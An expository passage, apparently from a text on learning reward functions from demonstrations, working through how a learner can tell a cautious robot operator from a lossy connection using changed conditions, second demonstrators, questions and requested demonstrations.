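When the penalty for delay is halved, fewer than 40 steps are enough on average to favour the correct explanation by 100 to 1. With the doors locked, a single wait rules out this model of the cautious operator.

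The calculation assumes, as Shah and colleagues do, that the operator plans the same way after the change. It also assumes that the operator knows the conditions have changed. An operator who waits at doors out of habit might keep waiting when the doors are locked, and would then look like one with a slow connection.

Locking the doors also helps if both explanations are partly true. If the operator then waits in 10 per cent of steps, the connection loses 10 per cent of commands. With the doors unlocked, the operator must have intended to wait with probability u, where

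0.2 = u + 0.1(1 − u),

so u is about 11 per cent.

A second demonstrator can rule out noise more easily than confirm it. If someone else uses the same connection and almost never waits, the connection can't be losing a fifth of the commands. But if the second person also waits 20 per cent of the time, the connection may be slow or both people may be cautious. A demonstrator known to ignore the doors would separate these cases, but then the learner relies on knowing that person's preferences.

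The learner could also ask the original operator, "Did you press 'go'?" The answer depends only on the operator's memory and honesty, and a log of the commands would work equally well. Asking whether the wait was worthwhile is less reliable. Armstrong and Mindermann note that even the order of questions can change what people report about their own values.

A robot can also ask for another demonstration. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), it asks for demonstrations that focus on features the person seems to have neglected, such as distance from the doors in this example. It then assigns a high β to those features and a low β to the others, while keeping the same underlying reward for both sets of demonstrations. This assumes people attend to the features the robot asks about.

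An operator who wants delays and collisions but always picks the worst action for getting them would wait exactly as often as the cautious operator under every change in the table. To rule out this explanation, the learner has to assume from the start that people tend to choose actions that help them get what they want.
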